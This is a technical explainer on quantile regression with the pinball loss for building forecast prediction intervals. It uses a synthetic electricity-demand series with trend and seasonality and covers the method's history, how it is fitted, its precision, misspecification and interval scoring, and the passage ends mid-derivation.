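# Quantile regression with the pinball loss for prediction intervals in forecasting, and its limits for trend and seasonality

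## What is a prediction interval, and why do trend and seasonality matter to it?

Quantile regression estimates a chosen percentile of an outcome from other variables, such as the date. For example, it can estimate the level that electricity demand will exceed only one month in twenty. A low percentile and a high one form a prediction interval, a range that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. Ordinary regression estimates the average outcome by minimising squared errors, while quantile regression minimises the pinball loss, an absolute error that weights over- and under-prediction differently. It does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve. Many series have a trend, meaning they grow or shrink over the years, and seasonality, meaning they repeat with the calendar, so the right interval for one month can be wrong for another.

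### A monthly demand series

Suppose a utility has recorded monthly electricity demand for six years, 72 observations in all. For each of the next 24 months it wants a range that will hold the actual figure 90% of the time. Demand in month $t$, in gigawatt-hours (GWh), follows

$$y_t = 500 + t + 40\cos\left(\frac{2\pi (t-1)}{12}\right) + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where month 1 is a January. Demand grows by 1 GWh a month. The cosine adds 40 GWh every January and takes away 40 every July. The last term, $\varepsilon_t$, is random, normally distributed around zero and independent from month to month. Its standard deviation is 20 GWh in the four months from November to February, when cold spells move demand about, and 6 GWh in the other eight. The series is artificial, so the correct interval is a matter of arithmetic, but the utility sees only the 72 numbers and not the formula.

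The Australian monthly electricity production series plotted in the textbook section *Time series patterns* looks much like this, with a strong upward trend and strong seasonality. The section defines a trend as a long-term increase or decrease, not necessarily in a straight line, and a seasonal pattern as one with a fixed and known period that comes from the calendar. Rises and falls without a fixed period are cycles, which usually last at least two years. On a short record, a trend and a cycle can look the same. For example, the section shows a fall in US Treasury bill contracts over 100 trading days that might be one side of a long cycle. A trend has to be fairly stable to be useful for prediction, as the textbook chapter *Time series components* points out, and it is often hard to distinguish from a sudden shift in level. The trend in the demand series is deterministic, meaning a fixed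 function of time, whereas a stochastic trend accumulates random shocks.

Noise is what remains of a series after trend and seasonality are removed. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, borrows the word from engineers, who call the predictable part of a series the signal, and uses it for both measurement error and natural unpredictable variability.

### Quantiles and intervals

The quantile of an outcome at level τ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value that the outcome falls at or below with probability τ. The median is the quantile at level 0.5. If several values qualify, or none does exactly, Koenker's *Quantile Regression* follows the convention of taking the smallest value $y$ for which $F(y) \ge \tau$, where $F(y)$ is the probability that the outcome is at most $y$. A conditional quantile is the quantile given the values of other variables, in the utility's case the month.

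The two differ greatly in a series with trend and seasonality. Without the noise, the 72 past values have a 5% quantile of about 479 GWh and a 95% quantile of about 595 GWh. That range is useless as a forecast for the following January, because the formula puts the centre of that month at 613 GWh, so demand would exceed the top of the range about four times in five. The correct 5% and 95% quantiles are 580 and 646 GWh for that January, and 529 and 549 GWh for the July after it. The July interval is 20 GWh wide, compared with 116 GWh for the pooled range.

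The ends of a prediction interval are quantile forecasts. The textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty* gives the example of an 80% interval made from the 10% and 90% quantiles. For the utility's 90% interval, the natural pair is 5% and 95%. Each interval also has a horizon $h$, the number of periods from the last observation to the period being forecast. The next January is at $h = 1$, and the last month the utility cares about is at $h = 24$.

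A 90% interval for each month applies to that month alone. Chatfield warns that separate intervals do not give the probability that at least one future value will fall outside its interval. If the 24 months are independent, the chance that all 24 values fall inside is $0.9^{24}$, or about 8%. The utility should expect two or three values to fall outside even when every interval has exactly 90% coverage. A band that contained the whole two-year path 90% of the time would have to be much wider.

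People also confuse prediction intervals with confidence intervals, and some textbooks use the second name for both. A confidence interval gives a range for a fixed but unknown parameter, such as the average level of demand, while a prediction interval gives a range for a future observation, which is itself random. For example, if a series has no trend or seasonality and its noise has a standard deviation of 12.5 GWh, a 90% confidence interval for the average from 72 observations is about ±2.4 GWh. For a single new observation, the textbook section *Prediction intervals* multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{1 + 1/T}$, where $T$ is the number of observations, which gives a 90% range of about ±20.7 GWh. With a hundred times as much data, the confidence interval would shrink to a tenth of its width, but the prediction interval would barely change, because more data doesn't reduce the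 noise in the next observation.

### The usual interval

Most software builds an interval by taking a point forecast and adding and subtracting a multiple of a standard deviation:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} \pm k\,\hat{\sigma}_h .$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}_h$ estimates the standard deviation of the error $h$ steps ahead. For one step ahead, the standard deviation of the residuals (the differences between the observed and fitted values) is a good enough estimate. The multiplier $k$ comes from the normal distribution and is 1.64 for a 90% interval and 1.96 for a 95% interval. Hitchcock's course notes, *STAT 520*, apply this method to monthly temperatures in Dubuque with a seasonal regression. The forecast for June 1976 was 68.3 degrees and the noise had a standard deviation of 3.7, so the 95% interval ran from 61.05 to 75.55.

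This recipe's symmetric interval is suitable only if errors above and below the forecast are equally likely and equally large. Its multiplier is right only if the errors are close to normal. Using one residual standard deviation for the whole series also treats every month as equally hard to forecast. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) has a similar example with real data: its 90% intervals for hourly electricity demand in New England extend 548.66 megawatts either side of the forecast at every hour of the year.

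In the demand series the last assumption is false, and the consequences are easy to work out. Suppose the utility estimates the trend and the seasonal pattern perfectly. Its residuals, pooled over the year, have a standard deviation of about 12.5 GWh, so the interval is the forecast plus or minus 20.6. From March to October that is more than three standard deviations of the noise, and the interval covers practically 100% of outcomes. From November to February it is barely one standard deviation, and coverage, the share of future observations that fall inside, drops to about 70%. Averaged over the year,

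$$\frac{8 \times 100\% + 4 \times 70\%}{12} = 90\% .$$

The interval keeps its promise on average. It fails in the months when demand is highest and a shortage is most likely.

### Coverage on average and coverage in each month

Statisticians call the yearly figure marginal coverage and the month-by-month figure conditional coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a range for a drug's effect. The ranges can contain the true effect for 95% of patients overall and still miss it for every patient under 25, if coverage for older patients is above 95%.

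They also show how hard the stronger property is to guarantee. Earlier work had proved that a method that assumes nothing about the distribution of the data can guarantee conditional coverage at every value of a continuous variable only if its intervals have infinite expected length. Barber and colleagues required only 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, and found that no method does essentially better than giving everyone a 99.5% interval. The utility's problem is easier because there are only twelve calendar months, so it could in principle treat each one separately. But it has only six observations of each month, which is very few for estimating a 5% tail. Any practical method has to combine data across months, and so has to assume something about how they resemble one another.

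Electricity forecasters face the same difficulty. *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pratap, 2026), which forecasts prices on India's green day-ahead market, shifts each fitted quantile by a single amount, computed from the errors of the most recent 30 days with all 96 quarter-hours of the day pooled together. This correction can make coverage right on average but still too low at some hours and too high at others. One can check for this by grouping the quarter-hours by something known in advance, such as the hour or the month. Grouping them by the actual price would be misleading, because the extreme groups would contain more than their share of misses even if the intervals were perfect. On daily demand in the Australian state of Victoria, *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) reports coverage close to the target at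 most horizons, but cautions that costly breaches of the upper limit can still occur when average coverage is satisfactory.

Measured coverage also varies by chance. Over 24 independent months, an interval with true coverage of 90% will miss five or more times in about one trial out of twelve, and the utility would then record coverage of 79% or less. Checking only the winter months leaves eight observations, which makes the measurement even less reliable. Measured coverage can vary still more when errors in neighbouring periods resemble each other, as hourly demand errors do. For this reason, *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* assesses a year of New England coverage by sampling blocks of consecutive hours, and compares the result with the textbook formula, which ignores the order of the observations.

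### Why estimate the two ends directly?

Seasonality matters partly because the spread of forecast errors often changes with the season. Fernández-Zapico, Hofman and Salazar (2025), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control of Charging Energy Hubs with Conformal Prediction*, tested day-ahead forecasts on 70 days from each season of 2021. Their average error for Dutch electricity prices was almost six times as large in autumn as in winter. For solar output it was about 30% larger in winter than in spring, and for the demand of charging cars it varied less. With only one year of data, the price difference is weak evidence of a regular seasonal pattern, since it could reflect events particular to autumn 2021, but it is good evidence against using one interval width for the whole year. Some older methods already let the width vary. Chatfield notes that in the multiplicative Holt-Winters method,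 where seasonal swings grow with the level of the series, intervals tend to be wider near a seasonal peak.

According to Chatfield, economic quantities that cannot fall below zero and that grow by a percentage each year tend to have residuals with a long upper tail. A symmetric interval then extends too far down and not far enough up. Taking logarithms of the data first often helps, and the ends of the interval keep their probabilities when converted back to the original units.

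Some decisions depend on only one end of the interval. *Choice under uncertainty* describes a baker who expects to sell 500 bagels, with a standard deviation of 80, and who loses $1.40 for each bagel short and 10 cents for each one left over. The right number to bake is the 93% quantile of demand, about 618, rather than the average. A utility deciding how much capacity to hold for January has a similar problem.

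One could instead keep the usual interval but drop the assumption that errors are normally distributed. Gardner argued that the assumptions behind theoretical intervals do not appear to hold in practice, measured the errors at each horizon, and applied the Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. On 111 test series, the resulting 95% intervals contained 95.8% of later observations. However, the Chebyshev multiplier for a 90% interval is 3.16, compared with 1.64 for the normal distribution, so using it would nearly double the width of the utility's interval in every month, including the eight where it is already too wide.

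Quantile regression gives each limit of the interval its own equation, with its own trend and seasonal pattern, so the interval can widen in winter and narrow in summer. But it estimates those limits less precisely, because only three or four of the utility's 72 observations will lie below a 5% line, and those few largely determine where the line goes. The usual formula uses all 72 to estimate one standard deviation, and it is the better choice if the errors really are normal and equally spread. Chatfield listed the formula's faults but still preferred it in general for its simplicity.

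### Origins of the method

Fitting a line by minimising absolute errors is older than least squares. In 1757 the Jesuit scholar Roger Boscovich, trying to estimate how flattened the Earth is from five measurements of a degree of latitude, proposed the line with the smallest sum of absolute errors among those whose errors add up to zero. A generation later, Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that the median minimises the sum of absolute deviations, as an article in the magazine Significance recounts, and he treated Boscovich's slope as a weighted median. The intercept was still in effect a mean, and Francis Edgeworth called the combination a "remarkable hybrid", a judgement that Koenker and Bassett (1985), in *On Boscovich's Estimator*, later confirmed mathematically. In 1888 Edgeworth dropped the requirement that the errors add up to zero, which gave median regression in its modern form, but his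 geometric procedure was awkward, and the method was little used until researchers recognised it as a linear programming problem in the 1950s. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, recalls knowing of nobody who had thought quantiles other than the median worth modelling before he and Gilbert Bassett took them up in the mid-1970s. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended median regression to every quantile by weighting the errors above and below the line unequally.

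## Why does minimising the pinball loss give a quantile, and how is the regression fitted?

The unequal weights that Bassett and Koenker put on errors above and below the line come from one short formula. Write $a$ for the prediction, $y$ for the outcome and $u = y - a$ for the error. At quantile level τ, the pinball loss is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{u<0\}$ equals 1 if the error is negative and 0 otherwise. An outcome above the prediction costs τ per unit, and an outcome below it costs $1-\tau$ per unit. At τ = 0.95, demand that exceeds the prediction by 1 GWh costs 0.95, while demand that falls short of it by 1 GWh costs 0.05. At τ = 0.5 both cost 0.5, so minimising the loss is the same as minimising absolute errors.

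The graph of the loss is a V with one arm steeper than the other. Economists call it the check function because it looks like a check mark. Machine-learning researchers usually call it the pinball loss, the name used in Takeuchi, Le and colleagues (2005), *Nonparametric Quantile Regression*. Losses of this shape are much older than either name, and Koenker traces them back at least to Edgeworth's 1888 article on banking. The baker's bagel costs are also a pinball loss. Dividing $1.40 and 10 cents by their sum gives 0.933 and 0.067, so minimising the expected cost gives the 93% quantile.

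### From the loss to the quantile

Let $F(a)$ be the probability that the outcome is at most $a$, and suppose a forecaster raises the prediction by a tiny amount. If the outcome lies below the prediction, which happens with probability $F(a)$, the error grows and the loss rises at the rate $1-\tau$. If the outcome lies above, which happens with probability $1-F(a)$, the error shrinks and the loss falls at the rate τ. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate

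$$(1-\tau)F(a) - \tau\,(1-F(a)) = F(a) - \tau .$$

Raising the prediction $a$ reduces the expected loss while $F(a)$ is less than τ and increases it once $F(a)$ is greater than τ. The minimum is therefore at $F(a) = \tau$, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. Arellano (2009), in *Quantile methods*, reaches the same result by differentiating the integral for the expected loss, and adds that the second derivative is the density $f(a)$. A density is never negative, so the expected loss is convex and a search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

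Minimising squared error gives the mean because the slope of the loss is proportional to the size of the error, so a distant outcome affects the prediction more than a near one. The slope of the pinball loss depends only on which side of the prediction the outcome is on.

The same thing happens in a sample. Take the five values 10, 12, 15, 19 and 30, and let τ = 0.75.

| Prediction | Loss from values above | Loss from values below | Total |
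|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.00 | 0.00 | 27.00 |
| 12 | 21.00 | 0.50 | 21.50 |
| 15 | 14.25 | 2.00 | 16.25 |
| 19 | 8.25 | 5.00 | 13.25 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 |

At a prediction of 19, for example, the only value above is 30, which is 11 units away and adds 11 × 0.75 = 8.25 to the loss. The values 10, 12 and 15 are a total of 20 units below and add 20 × 0.25 = 5. The total loss is linear between neighbouring data values. From 15 to 19, three values are below the prediction and two are above, so the slope is 3 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.75. From 19 to 30, four are below and one is above, so the slope is 4 × 0.25 − 0.75 = +0.25. The loss is therefore smallest at 19, which is the 75% quantile.

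If the largest value were 300 instead of 30, the answer would still be 19, because 30 and 300 are both above 19. The mean would rise from 17.2 to 71.2.

Sometimes a whole interval of predictions minimises the loss. At τ = 0.8 the slope between 19 and 30 is 4 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 0, so every prediction from 19 to 30 has the same total loss of 12.8. This happens in a sample of $n$ distinct values whenever $n\tau$ is a whole number. It can also happen in a population, if the distribution has a gap with probability exactly τ below it. The quantile is usually defined as the smallest minimiser, here 19.

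For six years of monthly data (72 values) and τ = 0.05, $n\tau$ is 3.6, and the unique minimiser is the fourth-smallest value. It is also the minimiser for every other τ between 3/72 and 4/72, or about 4.2% and 5.6%, so the estimates of the 4.5% and 5.5% quantiles are the same.

### From a single number to a regression

Quantile regression replaces the single prediction $a$ with a formula that depends on other variables. Let $x_i$ be the list of $p$ regressors for observation $i$, the first of which is usually the constant 1, and let $b$ be a list of $p$ coefficients. The prediction is $x_i'b$, the sum of each regressor times its coefficient, and the fitted coefficients are those that solve

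$$\hat\beta(\tau) = \arg\min_b \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_\tau(y_i - x_i'b).$$

The utility could use a constant, the month number, and one sine and one cosine that repeat every year, giving $p = 4$. The argument for a single number also applies at each value of $x$, where the conditional quantile minimises the expected loss. So if the true conditional quantile has the form $x'\beta$, those coefficients also minimise the expected loss overall.

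In *Quantile Regression in R*, Koenker fits such lines to the incomes and food spending of 235 working-class Belgian households from the nineteenth century. The median line rises by 0.56 francs for each extra franc of income. The 5% line rises by only 0.34 and the 95% line by 0.71, so the spread of food spending grows with income. Two households with high incomes and unusually low food spending tilt the least-squares line, so it starts too high and rises too slowly. Each quantile level is fitted separately, so the fitted lines can cross.

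### The linear program

No general formula gives the coefficients, and the sharp corner in the loss rules out the simple calculus that works for least squares. However, one can rewrite the problem as a linear program, which means minimising a linear function subject to linear constraints. As *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) sets it out, each residual splits into a positive part $u_i$ and a negative part $v_i$, and the problem becomes

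$$\min_{b,\,u,\,v}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\tau u_i + (1-\tau) v_i\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i = x_i'b + u_i - v_i,\quad u_i \ge 0,\ v_i \ge 0 .$$

At the minimum, at most one part of each residual is positive. The constraints alone would allow both to be positive, but subtracting the same amount from both would then reduce the loss and still satisfy the constraints. The utility's model has 72 equations, 144 residual parts and four coefficients.

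A solution passes exactly through $p$ of the observations. To see why, suppose a straight line ($p = 2$) passes through only one data point and is rotated about that point. Until the line meets another point, no residual changes sign, so the loss changes at a constant rate. If rotating one way raises the loss, rotating the other way lowers it, so the line can turn until it meets a second point without increasing the loss. With four coefficients, the same argument continues until the curve passes through four points. In principle, the utility could draw the curve through every set of four observations and keep the best one, but there are about 1.03 million such sets.

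The simplex method finds the best set without trying them all. It starts from one set of $p$ points and repeatedly swaps one point for another, choosing swaps that lower the loss, until none does. Geometrically, it moves along the edges of the region that the constraints allow. Interior-point methods move through the inside of that region instead. They add a penalty that grows near the boundary, take Newton steps (which use the function's curvature as well as its slope), and reduce the penalty as they approach the solution.

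The choice between the simplex and interior-point methods hardly matters for small problems. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly (2019), in *Fast algorithms for the quantile regression process*, timed a median regression with 500 observations and eight coefficients at 0.05 seconds by the simplex method and 0.02 seconds by an interior-point method. With 500,000 observations and 76 coefficients, the times were 622 and 21 seconds. The two methods gave numerically identical estimates. Koenker makes the simplex method the default in his R package and suggests switching to interior-point beyond a few thousand observations, far more than the utility's 72 months.

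Large problems can be made smaller before they are solved. For points off the fitted line, only the sign of the residual affects the fit. If some signs are obvious in advance, the program can merge all the points expected to lie above the line into one artificial observation, and do the same for those expected to lie below. It then checks these guesses against the finished fit and repeats the calculation if too many were wrong. Chernozhukov and colleagues use the fit at one quantile level to guess the signs at the next. For 99 levels, 20 regressors and 50,000 observations, this reduced the computing time from 1,084 seconds to 31.

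Very large datasets, and datasets with very many regressors, need other methods. According to *A Pathwise Coordinate Descent Algorithm for LASSO Penalized Quantile Regression* (2025), interior-point methods become very slow or run out of memory when there are as many regressors as observations. Gradient methods take many steps downhill that each need little computation. They use less memory and can share the work between computers. The undefined slope at the corner of the V causes problems for them, so many of them round the corner off.

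*Distributed Stochastic Smoothing ADMM for Penalized Quantile Regression* (2026) replaces the corner of the pinball loss with a short piece of parabola, as in the Huber loss, a standard mixture of squared and absolute error. If the parabola covers errors smaller than ε, the smoothing introduces an approximation term of ε/4 in the loss. *Quantile regression with generalized multiquadric loss function* (2025) uses a hyperbola that approaches the two arms of the V, and adjusts the size of each step using the previous one. A smoothed fit no longer has to pass exactly through $p$ points, and the share of points below it only approximates the share the exact method would give.

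### The share of observations below the fit

If the model has an intercept, the share of observations below the fitted line must be close to τ. Let $N$ be the number of observations strictly below the fit, and suppose that exactly $p$ lie on it. Shifting the whole fit up slightly costs $1-\tau$ for each of the $N + p$ points on or below it, and saves τ for each of the others. At the minimum this cannot reduce the loss, so

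$$(1-\tau)(N+p) - \tau(n-N-p) \ge 0, \quad\text{or}\quad \tau \le \frac{N+p}{n}.$$

Shifting the fit down saves $1-\tau$ for each of the $N$ points below and costs τ for each of the other $n-N$, which gives $N/n \le \tau$. Putting the two together,

$$\frac{N}{n} \le \tau \le \frac{N+p}{n}.$$

Koenker recalls that this result encouraged him and Bassett to treat the fitted lines as the regression version of sample quantiles. The result assumes that no fit with $p$ coefficients passes exactly through more than $p$ observations. This assumption fails for the stack-loss data, a well-known set of 21 measurements from a chemical plant. Eight of the observations lie exactly on one plane in four dimensions, so a fit with four coefficients can pass through all eight. In such cases, the number of observations on the fit replaces $p$ in the result.

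The two bounds are almost equal with thousands of observations, but they are loose with the utility's 72 observations and four coefficients. At τ = 0.05, $N$ can be anything from 0 to 3, and another four observations lie exactly on the curve.

The inequality follows from the intercept alone, so it holds even if the model is poor. Takeuchi and colleagues prove similar bounds for flexible curves with a roughness penalty, as long as the penalty does not apply to the intercept. Their example uses the acceleration of a dummy's head in motorcycle crash tests. Three median curves with different amounts of smoothing each have half the data on either side, although some follow the measurements more closely than others. A utility that finds 5% of its past observations below its 5% curve therefore learns almost nothing about how well the curve will perform next year.

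The other regressors impose similar conditions. For the month number, the condition is roughly that the points below the fit have the same average date as the whole series. So in a long series, the points below a fitted 5% line can't all come from the last few years. They could still come mostly from the beginning and the end, with few in the middle, if the true quantile follows a curve but the fitted line is straight.

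Because only the side of the fitted line on which an observation lies matters, moving it further away on the same side doesn't change the fit. This protects quantile regression against outliers in the outcome, such as a misrecorded month of demand. The protection is weaker in the far tails, where an outlier may be one of the few points that determine the line. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that there is no protection against outliers in the regressors. Regressors that are all functions of the date have no such outliers, but the first and last few months still influence the slope more than those in the middle.

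### Why extreme quantiles are imprecise

In a large sample of independent observations, the sample quantile is approximately normal around the true quantile $q_\tau$, with variance

$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n\,f(q_\tau)^2},$$

where $f(q_\tau)$ is the density of the outcome at the quantile. The density matters because it measures how many observations there are nearby. Where observations are dense, a small error in counting them moves the estimate very little. Where they are sparse, the next observation may be a long way off. The numerator $\tau(1-\tau)$ gets smaller towards the tails, which works in the opposite direction, but Arellano notes that the density usually wins.

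Suppose the utility had 72 observations with no trend or seasonality, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 12.5 GWh. This formula would give a standard error of about 1.8 GWh for the median, 3.1 GWh for the 5% quantile and 5.5 GWh for the 1% quantile. The usual method, the mean minus 1.64 standard deviations, estimates the same 5% quantile with a standard error of about 2.3 GWh. The sample quantile would need nearly twice as many observations to match it.

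When a distribution is skewed, one end of an interval can be estimated much more precisely than the other. The exponential distribution, for example, starts abruptly at zero and has a long upper tail. The standard error of its estimated 95% quantile is 19 times that of its estimated 5% quantile.

In a regression, the variance of the coefficients becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\tau(1-\tau)\,H^{-1}\,E[xx']\,H^{-1}, \qquad H = E\left[f(x'\beta(\tau)\mid x)\,xx'\right].$$

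The matrix $H$ contains the density at the fitted quantile, averaged over the regressors. Using the formula requires estimating that density, for example by counting the residuals within a chosen distance of zero. Few residuals lie near a 5% line through 72 points, and the estimate depends on the distance chosen. Bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to many samples redrawn from the data, avoids that choice.

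Neither approach is fully reliable in small samples. In simulations by Chernozhukov and colleagues, a test of a true hypothesis at the 85% quantile should have rejected it 5% of the time. With 100 observations, the test rejected it 13% of the time using the estimated density and 9% using the bootstrap. With 5,000 observations, both figures were 5%. The simulated observations were independent, but errors in neighbouring months of a real demand series are often similar, which usually makes the estimates less precise than these formulas imply.

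The normal approximation to the distribution of the estimates fails for quantiles far out in the tails. In the simulated example in *Extremal quantile regression*, the true distribution was skewed and had heavy tails, which the approximation missed. *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) found that, when the data were heavy-tailed, normal 90% confidence intervals for extreme quantiles contained the true value much less than 90% of the time. Intervals based on extreme value theory came close to 90%.

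The same work proposes a rule of thumb that the normal approximation is adequate if $\tau n/p$, the expected number of observations below the line per coefficient, is at least 15 to 20, or 30 to be cautious. With six years of monthly data, the value for the utility's 5% curve is 72 × 0.05 / 4 = 0.9, and reaching 15 would take 100 years of data. Even the median curve reaches only 9. A fit that fails this rule may still be useful, but the standard errors that software reports for the utility's 5% curve are a rough guide at best.

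### Quantiles under transformation

If $g$ is an increasing function, then $Y$ is at most $q$ exactly when $g(Y)$ is at most $g(q)$. The two events have the same probability, so

$$Q_\tau(g(Y)) = g(Q_\tau(Y)).$$

*Nonlinear Econometric Analysis* (Chernozhukov, 2007) uses the logarithm as an example. If the conditional quantile of $\ln W$ is $x'\beta(\tau)$, the conditional quantile of $W$ is $\exp(x'\beta(\tau))$, with no correction needed. Exponentiating the ends of an interval for $\ln W$ therefore gives the interval for $W$.

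Means do not have this property. The mean of the five values used earlier is 17.2, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 15.9. If the logarithm of demand is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the converted forecast is the median of demand, and multiplying it by $\exp(\sigma^2/2)$ gives the mean.

The rule also covers functions that are flat in places. If a quantity cannot be negative, a forecaster can fit an unrestricted line and replace any negative limit with zero, because the quantile of $\max(0, Y)$ is $\max(0, Q_\tau(Y))$. A decreasing function swaps the levels, so negating the 5% quantile of $Y$ gives the 95% quantile of $-Y$.

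The logarithm of a quantile of demand is the same quantile of log demand, but fitting a straight line to demand and fitting one to its logarithm give different models. The first implies growth by a fixed number of GWh a month, and the second implies growth by a fixed percentage, so at most one can be exactly right. Taking logarithms can also make the spread more even. In the Belgian data, Koenker shows that taking logarithms of both income and food spending removes most of the fanning, though some asymmetry remains.

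Means have the advantage that they add up. The mean of a year's demand is the sum of the twelve monthly means, but the 95% quantile of the year is not the sum of the monthly 95% quantiles. In the demand series, the sum of the monthly upper limits is 211 GWh above the expected total for the year. If the months are independent, the correct 95% limit for the year is only 71 GWh above the expected total, because high and low months partly cancel out.

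### When the linear form is wrong

All of this has assumed that the true conditional quantile has the form $x'\beta$. It rarely does. With least squares, a wrong formula still gives the linear approximation to the true average with the smallest mean squared error. Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2004), in *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure*, proved a similar result for quantile regression. Let $\Delta(x,b) = x'b - Q_\tau(Y\mid x)$ be the gap between the line and the true conditional quantile. With unlimited data, the fitted coefficients minimise

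$$E\left[w(x,b)\,\Delta(x,b)^2\right], \qquad w(x,b) = \int_0^1 (1-s)\, f\big(s\,x'b + (1-s)\,Q_\tau(Y\mid x)\,\big|\,x\big)\,ds .$$

The weight $w$ averages the outcome's density between the true quantile and the line, with more emphasis near the true quantile. If the gap is small, $w$ is about half the density at the true quantile. The fit is therefore most accurate where outcomes cluster tightly around the quantile and at regressor values that occur often.

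An earlier draft by Angrist and colleagues tested how much the weights matter in practice, using the earnings of American men in their forties in the 1980 census. The sample was large enough to compute the quantiles of log earnings directly at each level of schooling. At five quantile levels from 10% to 90%, the quantile regression line was close to these quantiles, and almost the same as a line fitted to them without the density weights. This is encouraging, but the density at each quantile varied little with schooling, so the result may not hold for the utility's data, where the density varies a lot with the season.

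The spread of demand jumps between October and November and drops between February and March, and a single sine and cosine cannot reproduce these abrupt changes. The table compares the true 5% quantile with the curve the utility would get if it fitted its four-coefficient model at τ = 0.05 to unlimited data. Both are given as distances in GWh below the centre of demand for the month.

| Months | True 5% quantile | Fitted curve | Chance of demand below the curve |
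|---|---|---|---|
| December, January | 32.9 | 30.0 | 7% |
| November, February | 32.9 | 27.0 | 9% |
| October, March | 9.9 | 21.8 | less than 0.1% |
| September, April | 9.9 | 15.8 | 0.4% |
| August, May | 9.9 | 10.6 | 4% |
| June, July | 9.9 | 7.6 | 10% |

The chance that demand falls below the curve averages 5% over the year because the model includes an intercept, but it is close to 5% only in May and August. The fit is worst in March and October, when the curve is 12 GWh too low. An error in that direction adds little to the pinball loss because the density of demand is tiny at such low values. July's weight in the formula is almost four times January's because summer demand is much less spread out.

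Angrist and colleagues also considered describing a misspecified fit as the linear prediction with the smallest expected pinball loss. They found this description unsatisfying for economists, who usually want the quantiles themselves, but made an exception for forecasting. A baker whose costs really are $1.40 and 10 cents has good reason to want the linear rule with the lowest expected cost, even if it is wrong on some days. The utility promised 90% for each month, so a curve that is right only on average over the year is not good enough.

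## How do two fitted quantiles make a prediction interval, and how is it judged?

To build its 90% interval, the utility fits the regression twice, once at τ = 0.05 and once at τ = 0.95. Demand falls below the true 5% quantile 5% of the time and above the true 95% quantile another 5% of the time, so it lies between them in the remaining 90%. If α is the share of outcomes that an interval is allowed to miss, the quantiles at levels α/2 and 1−α/2 give an interval of level

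$$\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right) - \frac{\alpha}{2} = 1-\alpha .$$

A 95% interval therefore uses levels 0.025 and 0.975.

Fitted curves are never exactly at the intended levels. If $F$ is the true distribution of demand in some month, an interval from $l$ to $u$ covers a share $F(u)-F(l)$ of outcomes, whatever levels the utility was aiming for. When the model with a trend and one yearly sine and cosine is fitted to unlimited data, the upper curve mirrors the lower one because the noise is symmetric. The interval then covers about 87% of outcomes in January, 82% in November, nearly 100% in October and 80% in July.

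Errors in the two curves can also cancel out. If the lower curve is really at the 2% level and the upper one at 92%, the interval still covers 90%, but demand exceeds the upper limit 8% of the time instead of 5%. That difference matters to someone deciding how much capacity to hold, so it helps to count misses above and below the interval separately.

### Equal tails and the shortest interval

An equal-tailed interval has the same probability in each tail, but it is not always the shortest interval with the required coverage. Suppose the time needed to repair a power cut follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 hours. The 5% and 95% quantiles are 0.5 and 30.0 hours, so the equal-tailed 90% interval is 29.4 hours long. The interval from 0 to 23.0 hours also has 90% coverage and is more than a fifth shorter, because it includes the very short repairs, which are the most common,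 and leaves out more of the long, thin upper tail.

Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) state in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* that, for a distribution with a single peak, the density must be the same at both ends of the shortest interval. If it were higher at one end, one could extend the interval there, cut more off the other end, and so shorten the interval while keeping the same coverage. The exponential density is an exception because it stops abruptly at zero, so its shortest interval starts there. For a symmetric distribution with one peak, such as the normal noise in the demand series, the equal-tailed interval is also the shortest.

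The shortest interval is hard to score. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that for many classes of distributions no score exists whose expected value is lowest only at the shortest interval. One of their examples uses two distributions. With α = 0.1, the first spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the second spreads 90% evenly between 0 and 2. Both put the other 10% between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% intervals are [0, 1] and [0, 2], so a suitable score would need a lower expected value for [0, 1] under the first distribution and for [0, 2] under the second. In a mixture of the two distributions, each interval's expected score is a weighted average of its expected scores under the two, so at some mixture the intervals must tie. But the shortest interval for every mixture is [0, 2], so it should always have the lower expected score.

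Brehmer and Gneiting left open whether a score for the shortest interval exists for narrower classes of distributions, such as mixtures of normal distributions. The pinball loss can score equal-tailed intervals because each end is a quantile. These intervals also remain equal-tailed after a change of units or a logarithm, because their quantiles convert directly, while the shortest interval for log demand does not generally convert into the shortest interval for demand.

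### The interval score

The usual score for an equal-tailed interval goes back to Robert Winkler's work in 1972. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(l,u;y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

The score is the width of the interval plus, when the outcome falls outside it, a penalty of 2/α times the distance to the nearest endpoint. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20. If the interval runs from 80 to 120 and the outcome is 130, the score is 40 + 20 × 10 = 240. If the outcome is 110, the score is 40.

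This score is the sum of the two pinball losses multiplied by 2/α. To prove it, take the three possible positions of the outcome.

If $y$ lies inside the interval, between $l$ and $u$, the lower quantile, at level α/2, has a loss of $(\alpha/2)(y-l)$. The upper quantile, at level 1−α/2, has a loss of α/2 for each unit the outcome falls below it, which gives $(\alpha/2)(u-y)$. The two losses sum to $(\alpha/2)(u-l)$, and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval's width.

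If $y$ lies above the interval, the losses add up to

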